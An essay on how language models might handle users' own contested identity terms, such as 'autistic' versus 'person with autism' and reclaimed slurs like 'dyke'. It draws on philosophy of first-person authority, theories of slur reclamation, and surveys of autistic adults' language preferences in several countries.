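# How language models should handle users' own contested terms for their identity

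## What the question is and how a model comes to choose a word

Many words for disabilities, illnesses, sexualities, genders and ethnic groups are contested terms, which some of the people they describe accept and others reject. Users often include these words in requests to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they mention who they are while asking for something else. Suppose a woman types "I'm autistic" and asks for help with a letter applying to her town's disability transport scheme. The model replies that many people with autism find crowded buses hard to manage, and offers a draft.

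The reply is polite and gives useful information about the buses, but it replaces her word for herself with another. She may not notice, may put it down to the model's usual way of writing, or may read it as a correction she did not ask for. Should the model have used her own word, the wording that a style guide recommends, or a sentence that avoids both? The same choice comes up when a user writes "I'm a diabetic", "I'm a transsexual" or "I'm an American Indian", because some other people in each group would rather not hear that term.

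### The basic terms

A user's self-description is the word or phrase they use for themselves, here "autistic". This is identity-first language, which puts the condition or identity first, as in "autistic person". Person-first language puts the person first, as in "person with autism". Both forms began as attempts to show respect. In *Don't Call Me a "Person With Disabilities," Please*, Etman traces person-first language to Swedish self-advocates with intellectual disabilities in the 1970s and to AIDS campaigners who wanted to replace "AIDS victim" with "person with AIDS". Identity-first language came later, as a response from people who regard disability as part of who they are. Etman, who is autistic, agrees with them. She writes that she would never call herself "a person with queerness", so she sees no reason to call herself "a person with disabilities".

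A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group, as "queer" does when a stranger shouts it at two men holding hands. A reclaimed term is a slur or insult that members of the targeted group use for themselves without contempt. Etman uses "queer" this way when she mentions in passing that she is a queer white woman. So it matters who is speaking. The in-group is the people a word describes, and the out-group is everyone else, which always includes a language model. Few people would mind a model repeating "autistic" even so, but a model that repeats a disabled user's "crip" is using a word the user might not accept from a non-disabled stranger. Philosophers have several competing explanations for why the speaker matters so much.

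A model can also either use a word, by applying it to someone, or mention it, by discussing or quoting it. A model that writes "as a queer man, you may want to know your rights" uses the word. It mentions the word when it explains how the meaning of "queer" changed over the last century, or when it drafts a letter of complaint quoting a landlord who shouted it. Some people object to a slur even inside quotation marks, so the distinction is helpful but does not settle whether a model should write the word.

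### Four situations

The easiest case is when the model addresses the woman about herself, as in "as an autistic person, you may qualify". Only her preference is involved, and she has just given some evidence of it, though not conclusive evidence. In *Communication About Autism*, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, the professional body for speech therapists in the United States, advises its members to discuss terms directly with the people they treat and warns that preferences change over time and between settings.

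When the model drafts a letter in her voice for her to sign, the official who reads it will take the words as hers. She can ignore it if the model replaces "autistic" with "a person with autism" in its own reply, but if she misses the same change in the draft, she will have described herself to the council in words she did not choose.

When the model speaks of the whole group, as in the remark about crowded buses, her self-description counts for less because she has told the model only about herself. A newsletter article, *Disability/Accessibility Language Choices*, describes an audience in which some members would take offence at "autistic" and others at "person with autism", and the writer cannot know which are which. The author chooses to use person-first language and put up with the complaints. ASHA's *Autism and Autism Spectrum Disorder* states at the start that it will use four terms,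 including "person with autism" and "autistic person", to reflect the variety of identities among the people it covers.

A user may also ask for text meant for other readers, such as a leaflet for parents or a message to colleagues. These readers have their own preferences, and some have forms to complete. ASHA notes that eligibility for certain services, including disability transport, depends on terms such as "impairment" or "disorder", even if the applicant dislikes them. Etman dislikes the person-first form but suggests it for legal and professional settings because the Americans with Disabilities Act uses it. Sometimes the text should not mention the user's identity at all. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's rules for its models in which a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model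 must not reveal the pregnancy she mentioned in another chat. A model could reveal a user's autism in the same way.

The transport letter fits two of these situations because it is written in her voice for an official. It can use both her word and the one the office looks for, as in "I am autistic (diagnosis: autism spectrum disorder)."

### Five candidate policies

Mirroring means that the model repeats the user's own term when it refers to the user or the user's group. Advice to human writers often comes close to this. The University of Vermont's *Ways to talk about autism* (2024) lists person-first and identity-first forms side by side and, under each, advises respecting the autistic person's preference because there is no consensus. Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022), in *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, call it a fundamental premise of disability scholarship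 and advocacy that nondisabled people should follow the words that disabled individuals choose for themselves. Repeating the woman's word does not commit the model to any view on whether she qualifies for the scheme. Critics may still worry that mirroring turns into sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

A model could instead follow a style norm, a rule about wording from an institution such as a publisher, a medical body or an AI developer. If the model applies the rule strictly, it uses the same wording for every user, even those who use a different term for themselves.

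In a milder version of that policy, the model uses a default term until the user states a preference. Google's *Choose language that benefits everyone*, a guide for people who write technical documentation, recommends the person-first form unless the writer knows that a specific community prefers the other. *Disability/Accessibility Language Choices* gives similar advice for individuals, recommending person-first language until you are certain that the person thinks of disability as an identity. Applying such a policy requires deciding what counts as stating a preference, since a user who writes "I'm autistic" might have chosen those words deliberately or might only have used the shortest phrasing.

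The newsletter's author also tells readers to ask immediately whether the person would prefer other language. Asking is a separate policy. It yields the best information of the five, but it requires an extra exchange about something the woman may think she has already answered.

Finally, the model can write the sentence without a label. ASHA recommends this in some cases. For example, a clinician might write "person who uses gesture and picture symbols" instead of "nonverbal person". Such a description is often more informative than the label, but it works less well when an office has to match an applicant to a category.

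Applied to the opening exchange, with a person-first rule and a person-first default, the policies produce the following.

| Policy | Reply to the user | Opening of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the user | "Many autistic people find crowded buses hard to manage." | "I am autistic and I am applying for…" |
| Follow a style norm | "Many people with autism find crowded buses hard to manage." | "I am a person with autism and I am applying for…" |
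| Use a default term until the user states another | "Autistic people" if her "I'm autistic" counts as a stated preference; otherwise "people with autism" | "I am autistic" or "I am a person with autism", on the same test |
| Ask | "Should the letter describe you as autistic, as a person with autism, or in some other way?" | No draft until she answers |
| Leave out the label | "Crowded buses can be hard to manage." | "Noise and crowding prevent me from using ordinary buses, and I am applying for…" |

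A developer can choose different rows for different situations. A model could mirror the woman's term in her letter, use a default term for remarks about the group, and ask only when a document has legal weight. The appeal of each row also depends on the word. If she had written "I'm a crip", mirroring would have the model apply a reclaimed slur to a whole group, so leaving out the label would be more appealing than it is here.

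### Where a model's wording comes from

Nobody reading the reply could tell why the model wrote "people with autism". The phrase might reflect a rule, a habit or a guess about the reader. A model's wording can come from four sources.

The earliest influence on a model's choice of word is the text on which the developer first trained it. In this stage the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, as the developer repeatedly adjusts it to make the word that actually followed more probable. If hospital pages, research papers and charity leaflets mostly use "people with autism" in sentences about transport and support, the model will tend to do the same. Robertson and colleagues point out that training data lean towards "historical and mainstream language use", and towards American and European usage. They mention "Asian", which usually means people of East Asian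 heritage in Australia and mostly people of South Asian heritage in Britain. A model trained mainly on one country's usage may misread a user from the other.

In the next stage, preference training, the developer collects preference data, which are records of which of two model answers people or models judged better. The developer usually uses these to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then uses its scores to train the language model. This process can favor one term even if no one involved holds a view about autism. Suppose the clearer of two drafts of the transport letter happens to say "person with autism". The judge picks it for its clarity, but the record shows only which draft won, so training can reward the wording as well. Whether this happens, and how much, depends on the mathematics of the scoring and on what the other records contain.

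A developer's written principles can also affect which word a model chooses, because the developer can use them to produce training examples and grade answers. Anthropic says the constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them, is a crucial part of training and directly shapes what Claude does.

Instructions are the third source, and the quickest to change. The developer or the operator (a company or institution that builds its own service on the model) can place a system prompt, a text that users often never see, before the start of a conversation. Lawfare quotes an instruction in Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt to leave out bullet points and bold type whenever a person asks for that. An instruction about person-first language would work the same way. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2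 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt.

Instructions can conflict, so developers rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the ranking in the company's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Hints from context can override defaults on tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. A contested term could fall under either kind of default. If the choice between "autistic" and "with autism" is a question of style, the woman's own usage is enough to change the model's wording. If one of the terms carries a claim about what autism is, as some people on each side believe, her usage alone should perhaps not be enough. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),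 it removed most of the detailed guidance on style, leaving style to adapt to what people prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under the new version, a preference the model has only inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So if an operator such as a hospital told its assistant to write "people with autism", that instruction would override any preference the model inferred from "I'm autistic".

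The last source is the conversation itself, and anything the product has stored from earlier ones. A model predicts each word from all the text before it, so a user's earlier use of "autistic" can make the model more likely to use the word too. When one person's wording becomes more like the other's during a conversation, this is called linguistic convergence.

Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, distinguishes two main ways that earlier conversations reach the model. A standing instruction is text that the user writes once and that accompanies every chat. ChatGPT's free plan allows 1,500 characters, more than enough for "say autistic, not person with autism". Memory is what the assistant retains on its own. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that OpenAI's new memory system carries context between chats and updates what it has stored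 over time.

The user writes a standing instruction herself, but the software writes a memory. Gaertner (2026) argues in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that such a record holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". From the transport letter, a product might store that the user is autistic, that she prefers the word "autistic", or that she likes to disclose her autism to officials. She has said only the first of these. Under OpenAI's October rules, as KIberblick summarises them, the model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a request made in one setting into a lasting preference unless the user says so.

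## Philosophical arguments about who decides what a person is called

The woman applying for disability transport has told the model that she is autistic. Philosophers have examined whether such a statement gives a person any right to have others use the word, mostly in connection with gender, where relatives, officials and strangers often refuse to accept what a person says she is. Their central idea is first-person authority, the special standing people have when they speak about themselves. For example, a doctor needs an unusual reason to contradict a patient who says she has a headache.

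### The case for the person's own word

Bettcher (2009), in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, argues that trans politics should start from the principle that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. Her defence is ethical, because she holds that accepting what a person says about her gender is part of respecting her as someone who runs her own life. One might instead defend the principle by saying that people know themselves best, but people also deceive themselves, and that defence would let anyone who knew a person better than she knew herself overrule her.

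Bettcher also holds that, in the trans communities she describes, a speaker who says "I am a woman" is taking on the category and the reasons for acting that go with it, rather than reporting that she meets a list of criteria. Someone who says "I am a philosopher" can similarly be committing herself to taking the norms of philosophy seriously, while remaining free to argue with them.

Woollard (2026) builds on this view in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, arguing that if claiming a gender is an act, then a successful act makes the person that gender, and nobody else can perform it for her. An outsider who wants to show that the act has failed has to know how she understands her life and how she has behaved throughout it. Outsiders almost never know this, and trying to find out usually invades her privacy. A weak answer under questioning does not prove much either. Woollard imagines someone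 who is asked why she loves her partner and says that he does the dishes every night. A hostile questioner might conclude that she values him as household help, and miss that the dishes stand for his commitment to an equal partnership.

It follows that outsiders should not assign someone an identity before that person claims it. Woollard describes Sam, who sincerely says she is a man until she comes out as a trans woman in 2022, and her friend Anna, who came out years earlier and recognises her own experiences in what Sam tells her. In 2020 Anna may think it would make sense for Sam to be a woman, but she cannot know that Sam is one, because Sam has not claimed it. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a user who writes "I got an autism diagnosis last year". She has reported a medical fact but may not think of herself as autistic, so a model that replies "as an autistic person, you may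 qualify" assigns her an identity she has not claimed.

Dembroff and Saint-Croix, in *'Yep, I'm Gay'*, defend a similar duty without any theory of what a woman is. They start from agential identity, their term for an identity that a person makes available to others. The person must identify with a group, show this outwardly in some way, and accept that others will place them in the group as a result. A young man who comes out to his parents as gay has done all of this. If they tell him he is confused and keep asking after his girlfriend, he still has the agential identity, but he does not get to live as a gay man at home. Dembroff and Saint-Croix argue that others have a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something outweighs it, to give such claims "uptake", which means going along with them.

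Their account helps with users who simply chose the shortest phrasing. Bill Clinton identifies as a Democrat, they write, and George R. R. Martin as a fantasy author. Both men would agree that they are over five foot five, but probably neither identifies with his height. "I'm diabetic" can express an identity or just state a fact, and the model can't tell which from the words alone. A user who mentions diabetes as she might mention her height loses nothing if the model writes "people with diabetes", but one who thinks of herself as a diabetic may feel that the model has overlooked part of how she sees herself. Repeating the user's term is safer, since it does no harm to a user who doesn't care about the wording.

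*Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability* (Kapusta, 2016) describes the psychological, moral and practical harms of misgendering. The psychological harms include anxiety and fatigue from repeated small slights. The moral harms arise because a woman whom everyone describes as a man loses self-respect and any say in how others describe her. In practical terms, a trans woman whose identity card has the wrong gender marker has to explain herself to police officers and insurers.

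Kapusta's main example is Laura, a fictional trans woman of about fifty-five who goes for a prostate examination. Her doctor calls her a man, reasoning that the word is accurate for this purpose. Laura objects to the word but doesn't dispute the anatomy, which he knows more about than she does. He can discuss the examination just as well without calling her a man.

Kapusta's argument counts against two authorities to which a model might appeal, expert opinion and majority usage. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and they changed their minds after gay people and others organised against the classification. Laura's support group calls her a woman, and its members speak English as competently as anyone, so the only support for a majority's different use of the word is that more people share it. A model's default terms come largely from expert writing and majority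 usage, so neither source can show by itself that a default is acceptable.

All of these arguments concern whether others accept a person as a member of a group. The woman with the transport letter has a smaller complaint, because the model still describes her as autistic, only in different words. An argument for using her exact word needs a further step, and the best candidate is a comparison with names. Woollard discusses a proposal by the philosopher Graham Bex-Priestley that a person's gender works like a name, which the person settles by adopting or declaring it. Nobody has to show that "Margaret" accurately describes a woman for it to be her name. A colleague who calls her Maggie once has done little wrong, but if he continues after she objects, he is being rude, even though everyone knows whom he means.

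On this comparison, replacing "autistic" with "a person with autism" is a minor fault that becomes more serious with repetition and after a correction. In *Call me by my name*, Bianchi (2024) gives a reason to take even minor cases seriously: labels help construct people's identities as well as describe them.

### Courtesy and assertion

A speaker can use a person's chosen word while privately rejecting it. Woollard takes an example from the philosopher Gus Turyn. Dana meets Chris, who is nonbinary, in a bar. Dana thinks that everyone is either a man or a woman and that Chris is really a man, but she says "they" all evening to avoid giving offence. Nothing she says is wrong, yet Chris would have reason to feel hurt if they found out what she thought. Kapusta makes a related complaint about people who would call Laura a woman only out of kindness. Laura would hear this as a "pitying concession"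 to someone mistaken about her own gender.

Dembroff and Saint-Croix ask for less. They define respecting an identity as acknowledging it and helping others to acknowledge it, which does not involve endorsing it. The disagreement is partly about what a speaker commits to by using a word. A model that writes "as an autistic person, you may qualify" treats the woman as autistic, which nobody disputes. The wording may faintly suggest that autism is a trait and not an illness, though many people write "autistic" without meaning that. So the speaker can be courteous here with almost no loss of honesty. The loss is greater when people dispute whether someone belongs to the group at all, because a speaker who uses the word as an ordinary description then takes a side.

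Dana's case is hard to apply to a language model because people disagree about whether a model believes anything. Another of Turyn's cases applies more easily. At a party, Evan hears Fatima say that she is a trans woman. He treats her as a woman but counts her statement as only weak evidence, whereas he would treat the same statement as decisive if it came from a woman he believed was not trans. A model can reproduce this double standard by writing that one user "is a woman" and that another "identifies as a woman", or by calling a user autistic in conversation and then putting the word in quotation marks in a summary for her doctor. Users and testers can check for such differences without settling what the model believes.

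### Objections and replies

Bex-Priestley reports meeting activists who say that appeals to the harm of misgendering are immoral because they use guilt to make people say untrue things. Woollard thinks this complaint gets stronger if others must believe a person's claim as well as speak accordingly, because it would be strange to demand a belief while admitting that there is no good evidence for it. Woollard replies that there is no untruth, because a successful claim makes itself correct, and the person who makes it has far better evidence than anyone else about whether it succeeds.

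That reply depends on Bettcher's account of gender claims and does not cover every contested term. Dembroff and Saint-Croix mention that someone can identify as Scottish because she has been misinformed about where she was born. A model can call her Scottish but still needs her actual birthplace to help with her passport form. A user who calls himself diabetic after reading about the symptoms has not shown that he needs insulin. In such cases, the model can use the user's term and check the fact when something depends on it.

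Sometimes the question of what to call a person cannot be neatly separated from the question of what is true of them. Rachel Dolezal went on identifying as Black, and asking others to see her that way, after people learned that her parents were white. Dembroff and Saint-Croix do not decide her case, but they point out that accepting her claim would change what race is, from something that depends at least partly on ancestry to a matter of desire and sentiment. Other people have a stake in that change, so one person's say-so cannot settle it.

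Even for gender, Woollard holds that the authority has limits. Some people announce that they identify as an attack helicopter, to force others either to accept an absurdity or to stop taking gender claims seriously. Woollard easily dismisses this as mockery. A harder case is the person who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs in 2022 and whose lawyers said days later that their client was nonbinary. Woollard agrees with Rowan Bell, who compares the killer's claim to shouting "I am your friend!" at someone while trying to murder them. On this view, the attack is good evidence that the claim fails, even if the killer was sincere. Dembroff and Saint-Croix add that nobody is obliged to recognize an identity that causes undue harm, such as that of a white nationalist who wants others to see his cause as noble.

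*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* goes further and rejects any unqualified duty to accept what people say they are. It proposes a weaker authority, under which others may challenge a self-identification and a person who can answer the challenges has a right to recognition. This would be a poor rule for a model asked to help with a letter, though it may suit a court or a sports federation. The user would have to defend herself before getting any help, and Woollard's point about privacy is a reason not to question her.

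Another objection is that speakers have consciences and vocabularies of their own. *Contested Slurs* describes a woman who praises the work ethic of "Orientals". When her companion asks her to stop using the term because it has become derogatory, she answers that this is just what they're called and that she means nothing rude by it. She may be sincere, since people learn their words early and some hold real convictions about what those words mean. But her companion is only asking her to drop one word, not to say anything she thinks is false. A duty to avoid a term that someone rejects is easier to meet than a duty to use the term they prefer, and a speaker who objects to using either term can usually use the person's name or "you" instead.

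The objection is weaker for a model in one respect, because a model can so easily change a word for one user. Whether a model has a conscience is an open question, but its developer and the operators who build on it do have views. A hospital, for example, may have reasons for not wanting its assistant to call a patient by a slur, even if the patient has asked it to.

The most important practical objection is that one group member's word can offend other members. If a user calls herself a transsexual, "as a transsexual, you may need a new passport" is appropriate, but "transsexuals often need new passports" also applies the term to the many trans people who dislike it. Kapusta offers a test for sentences about a whole group, which is to consider what would happen to trans women, including those at the margins of the group, if everyone adopted a given usage. Kapusta devised it for definitions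 in academic philosophy, which few people ever hear, but it suits a widely used model better because the model's default term already reaches a very large number of people.

Some terms are not up to the individual. Woollard mentions sign names, the personal signs that Deaf people use instead of spelling out a name. A hearing person cannot choose their own and has to receive one from a member of the Deaf community. Many people feel similarly about reclaimed slurs.

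### Four accounts of reclaimed words

A lesbian who calls herself a dyke does not give her straight colleague the right to call her one. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes the word as still taboo, and the Dyke Marches held in many cities as partly an effort to reclaim it. Queer people also differ about the word. Of the four trans and non-binary annotators who told the researchers about themselves, all identified with "queer" and two with "dyke".

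Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore use the idea of a social ban to explain why it matters who says a slur. On their account, "dyke" need not mean anything different from "lesbian". People have banned the word, and a speaker who breaks the ban offends those who respect it. Quoting the word also breaks the ban, which would explain why some people object to a slur even inside quotation marks. Some members of the group are exempt, much as a family may use a nickname that would be insolent from a stranger, so two people can say the same sentence and only one of them gives offence.

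The account doesn't explain why people ban these words in particular, or why those exempt from the ban so often use them to express pride. Lepore has since moved away from it, and in *Inflammatory Language* rejects explanations based on either taboo or meaning, arguing that slurs sting because some occurrences of them set off negative associations. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) replies to a version of this view that Lepore developed with Una Stojnić. Antony argues that hearers take offence at a sound because they recognise it as a particular word, and that an account that starts from the word can better explain why a reclaimed slur still hurts when someone uses it as a slur.

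Claudia Bianchi argues that members of a group who call each other by a slur are being ironic. A woman who comes in soaked and says "lovely weather" is repeating the forecast while showing that she thinks it was wrong. In the same way, a lesbian who greets a friend as a dyke repeats what bigots say while showing that she rejects their contempt. This works only if the friend can tell that she rejects it. Being a lesbian helps a great deal, because hardly anyone will suspect her of despising lesbians. A straight man who says the same thing in the same tone gives his hearers much less evidence of what he means, and on Bianchi's account this matters more than whether he has permission.

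Robin Jeshion argues instead that a reclaimed word has acquired a second meaning alongside the old one. She distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word openly to express dignity in belonging to it, and in time outsiders can use it too. This has happened with "queer", and universities now offer courses in queer studies. In insular reclamation, members use the word to express camaraderie with each other, and outsiders may not use it, as with the n-word. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to study content moderation, and reports that members of the same group often disagreed about particular posts.

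Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025) observe in *A metapragmatic stereotype-based account of reclamation* that theorists who think a slur's contempt is part of its meaning usually explain reclamation as a change in that meaning. In *Slur Reclamation*, Jusińska (2021) looks at the histories of "queer" and the n-word and combines this explanation with the one based on irony, arguing that ironic use helps to change the word's meaning. If so, the right explanation for a word may depend on how far its reclamation has gone.

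But a second, friendly meaning of "dyke" does not by itself explain why outsiders may not use it. Katherine Ritchie argues that the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends partly on who is speaking, as it does with "I" and "we". On her account, a lesbian who says "dykes" means roughly "we lesbians". Her straight colleague cannot include himself in "we lesbians", so his hearers hear only the slur. This explains the restriction well for words that outsiders still may not use, but it fits "queer" less well, because many people who are not queer now use that word without implying that they are.

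### "Write my bio" and "call me a dyke"

These accounts are about human speakers, so applying them to a language model requires inference. Suppose a user writes "I'm a dyke, write my bio", and the model drafts "I'm a dyke, a carpenter and a terrible cook". Although the model typed the sentence, the user will be the one saying it. She is exempt from the prohibition on the word, her readers can see that a lesbian is speaking, the friendly meaning is open to her, and "we lesbians" includes her. The model can therefore write the word on all four accounts. The only difficulty comes from a very strict version of the prohibition, on which merely producing the word gives offence. Even then, it is hard to see whom the model has offended, since only the user has read the bio so far, and she asked for it.

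Many bios, however, are in the third person. On Jo's own website, readers will assume that "Jo is a dyke and a carpenter" is her wording. In a conference programme they may take it for the organisers' wording, and then Jo's exemption, her evident irony and her "we" no longer justify the word. It would be acceptable only if it had a pride sense that outsiders already share. The model can avoid this problem by writing in the first person or by making clear whose word it is, as in "Jo, who calls herself a dyke, builds staircases". That phrasing might sound sceptical in other settings, but here readers need to know that the word is Jo's. The model could also reasonably ask where the bio will appear.

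Now suppose she asks the model to call her a dyke. This time the model is the speaker, and the accounts lead to different answers.

If the problem is a prohibition, whether the model may use the term depends on whether she can grant an exemption. People let outsiders use private nicknames, and in a private chat there is nobody else to offend. But she cannot lift the prohibition on behalf of other lesbians, so her permission would no longer apply once the model wrote about lesbians in general or a second person joined the chat.

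On Bianchi's account, the model may use the word as long as the model obviously does not share the bigot's contempt. The user's request does much to make that obvious. "Nice staircase, dyke" may sound as she intended, but "Sorry, dyke, I can't help with that" probably won't, because a refusal gives her a reason to wonder about the attitude behind it. A model that follows her request mechanically will eventually write the second sentence.

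Under Jeshion's distinction, the answer depends on which kind of reclamation the user has in mind. The Dyke Marches look like pride reclamation, which outsiders can eventually join. If she and her friends use the word among themselves as a sign of closeness, the reclamation is insular, and a model that uses the word is intruding even if she invited it to. Her request is some evidence that she does not see it that way. Ritchie's account is the least permissive. If the word means something like "we lesbians", a model that uses it either claims to be a lesbian or uses the word in its slur sense. The model could still mention the word, for example to confirm that it appears in the bio.

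Bolinger (2015) argues in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* that a slur offends because the speaker chose it over a neutral word, which signals that the speaker endorses the slur and its associations. This argument applies whichever account is right. When a user has asked the model to use "dyke", its choice of the word shows only that it is following her request. If she had written "lesbian" and the model had answered with "dyke", the choice would be the model's own and she could fairly take offence. The same reasoning supports caution when a user has used the word once in passing without asking the model to use it.

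Leaving "dyke" out of her bio would also affect her more than declining to call her one. The omission changes how she presents herself to other people, whereas a model that declines to address her as a dyke can still call her Jo or "you", and she loses very little. So there is a good case for writing the word in her own voice whenever she uses it of herself. The case for saying it to her is weaker and depends on an explicit request and a private conversation.

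### For and against person-first wording

Anyone may write "person with autism" without a group's permission, but people dispute what the word order implies. Advocates of the phrase worry about reducing people to a diagnosis. The psychologist Beatrice Wright, who studied how people respond to disability, argued that observers tend to generalize from a single characteristic, so that someone who knows a man is blind starts to make assumptions about his intelligence or mood. On this view, phrases such as "the disabled" or "an epileptic" encourage these assumptions because they describe people only by their condition. "A person with epilepsy" reminds the reader that there is more to know. Whether the wording changes how readers judge people is an empirical question.

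A more modest argument also supports person-first wording as a default. Many people have a condition without identifying with it, and "has epilepsy" attributes only the condition. This fits the rule, suggested by Woollard's discussion of Sam and Anna, that outsiders should not claim an identity on someone's behalf.

The autistic activist Jim Sinclair made the best-known case against person-first language in a 1999 essay. Sinclair argued that "person with autism" wrongly suggests that one could take away the autism and have the same person left, because autism affects how a person perceives and thinks, and without it they would be someone else. English normally uses adjectives for characteristics that people regard as important and unobjectionable, and nobody describes a woman as "a person with femaleness". Sinclair concluded that those who insist on separating the person from the autism must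 think autism is so bad that it is hardly consistent with being a person.

The part about adjectives is the weakest, because people also speak of "a woman with talent" or "a man with a sense of humour" as praise. Sinclair's point about separation is stronger. It is persuasive for autism and for deafness from birth, but much less so for cancer, which most patients would gladly lose without fearing they would become someone else. The point therefore cannot support one rule for every condition, and a developer that wrote a single instruction for all of them would get some wrong.

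The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher objected instead that writers apply the person-first rule unevenly. They write "children with autism" but "typical children", and seldom "children with typical development". If authors mostly reserve the construction for people with stigmatised conditions, it comes to mark those people out, even if every author means well. Unlike Sinclair's objection, Gernsbacher's would disappear if writers used the person-first form for everybody or for nobody.

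The disagreement about grammar reflects a disagreement about what disability is. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* (Allen, Mellon and colleagues, 2024) describes two models. On the medical model, the individual has a deficit and should adapt to what society regards as normal. On the social model, disability results from an environment that fails to support people, so the environment should adapt. In the paper's example, a therapist following the medical model may try to reduce repetitive movements such as hand flapping, while one following the social model may teach the people nearby to accept them.

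Person-first wording is only loosely connected to the medical model of disability, and identity-first wording to the social model. Many British supporters of the social model say "disabled people" because they mean people whom society disables, and they object that "people with disabilities" locates the problem in the person. Those who prefer "autistic people" use the same grammar but usually mean nearly the reverse, that autism is part of the person. Repeating a user's word "autistic" therefore doesn't commit a model to any theory of autism, and there is little reason to treat the choice as a question of truth rather than style.

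The psychologists Dana Dunn and Erin Andrews proposed in 2015 that their profession use both person-first and identity-first wording. They accepted the advocates' reason for person-first wording, but they also thought identity-first wording lets people claim disability as a culture and a source of pride. Using both works well in a long article about a group, where everyone's preferred form can appear at least some of the time. In a one-page letter about one woman, it would look careless, and a user who had written "autistic" might take each "with autism" as a correction.

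Allen and colleagues used identity-first wording throughout, and capitalised "Autistic" to reflect the community's culture. They say they chose the wording out of respect for what the majority of autistic people currently prefer. Someone with no view about Sinclair's argument could accept that reason, provided that the majority does prefer it.

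## Surveys of preferred terms and counts of printed usage

Most autistic adults in the United States seem to prefer identity-first language. Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, in *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language*, surveyed 728 people, including 299 autistic adults, of whom 87% preferred identity-first language for themselves and 13% preferred person-first. Disability Scoop's *‘Autistic’ Or ‘Person With Autism’?* (2022) reports that most of the 81 parents also preferred identity-first language, but the 207 professionals and the 44 relatives and friends leaned towards person-first. The 97 people with no connection to autism split about evenly. A default that a model learned from professionals' writing could therefore differ from what most autistic adults in this sample would choose.

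Bosman and Thijs (2023) point out in *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community* that the two percentages add up to 100 because respondents had to pick one form or the other. Someone who slightly preferred "autistic" counted the same as someone who couldn't bear "with autism", and someone who didn't care still had to choose.

In *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022) asked 654 autistic adults in 30 countries, all fluent in English, which terms they would be "happy to use", and let them choose as many as they liked. Of these adults, 79.5% chose "autistic person", 67.4% chose "autistic", and 23.9% chose "person with autism" or one of its more clinical variants. The pattern for these terms did not differ significantly among the six countries with at least 50 respondents each (Australia, Canada, Ireland,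 New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), so there is little reason to give Irish and Australian users different defaults.

A separate question in the same survey asked about whole phrases. 85.0% of respondents chose "is autistic" and 39.1% chose "has autism". So at least 15% of the sample would say that somebody "has autism" but would not call them a "person with autism". A model that treats "has autism" and "person with autism" as interchangeable will sometimes use the wrong one.

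How a survey counts answers can change the result a great deal. DART, an autism research group at the University of Edinburgh, discusses a British survey by Kenny and colleagues in which about 60% of autistic respondents endorsed "autistic" when they could tick several terms. When they could tick only one, it still came first, but with about 20%. *"It Defines Who I Am" or "It's Something I Have"* (Bury, Jellett and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 198 adults in Australia both rated and ranked the terms. "Autistic" was among the best-rated terms, but "person on the autism spectrum" had the best average rank, because many respondents ranked "autistic" last and very few ranked it in the middle. "On the autism spectrum" may still be a poor compromise, since only 32.4% of Keating's respondents were happy to use it.

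### The Dutch results

Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, expected to find the same preference in the Netherlands but found the opposite. Of 1,026 autistic adults, 68.3% preferred person-first wording, 22.7% preferred identity-first, and 9.0% gave another answer or had no clear preference. Of 286 parents of autistic children, 82.5% preferred person-first.

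Some of the gap may come from the question. The researchers asked, in Dutch, "Which label do you prefer when it comes to people with autism?", which already contains the most popular answer. They also asked about the group, whereas the American figure of 87% concerns what people call themselves. Translation matters too, because a respectful English phrase can sound worse in literal Dutch. Of the two identity-first options, 16.9% of the adults chose "autisten", a noun like the English "autistics", and only 5.8% chose the Dutch for "autistic people". Dutch speakers use some of these words as insults, and Bosman and Thijs add that swearing with the names of diseases is relatively common in the Netherlands.

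Buijsman and colleagues also recruited differently, through the Netherlands Autism Register, whose members answer a yearly questionnaire on many subjects. Many had joined long before anyone asked them about terminology. The earlier British and Australian studies used convenience samples (whoever was easy to reach), recruited partly through social media and online forums, where activists who favour identity-first wording are probably easier to find.

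Sampling probably doesn't explain all of the difference from the English-speaking countries, because Bosman and Thijs also used a convenience sample and still found a lean towards person-first wording. They reached 215 Dutch autistic adults through personal contacts and disability networks, and asked them to pass the survey link on. Respondents rated how they would feel if someone told them "you have autism" or "you are autistic", from 1 (really undesirable) to 7 (really desirable). The averages were 4.49 and 4.00, so the lean was milder than in the register, and respondents were on average neutral about "you are autistic". Language or culture therefore probably accounts for part of the difference.

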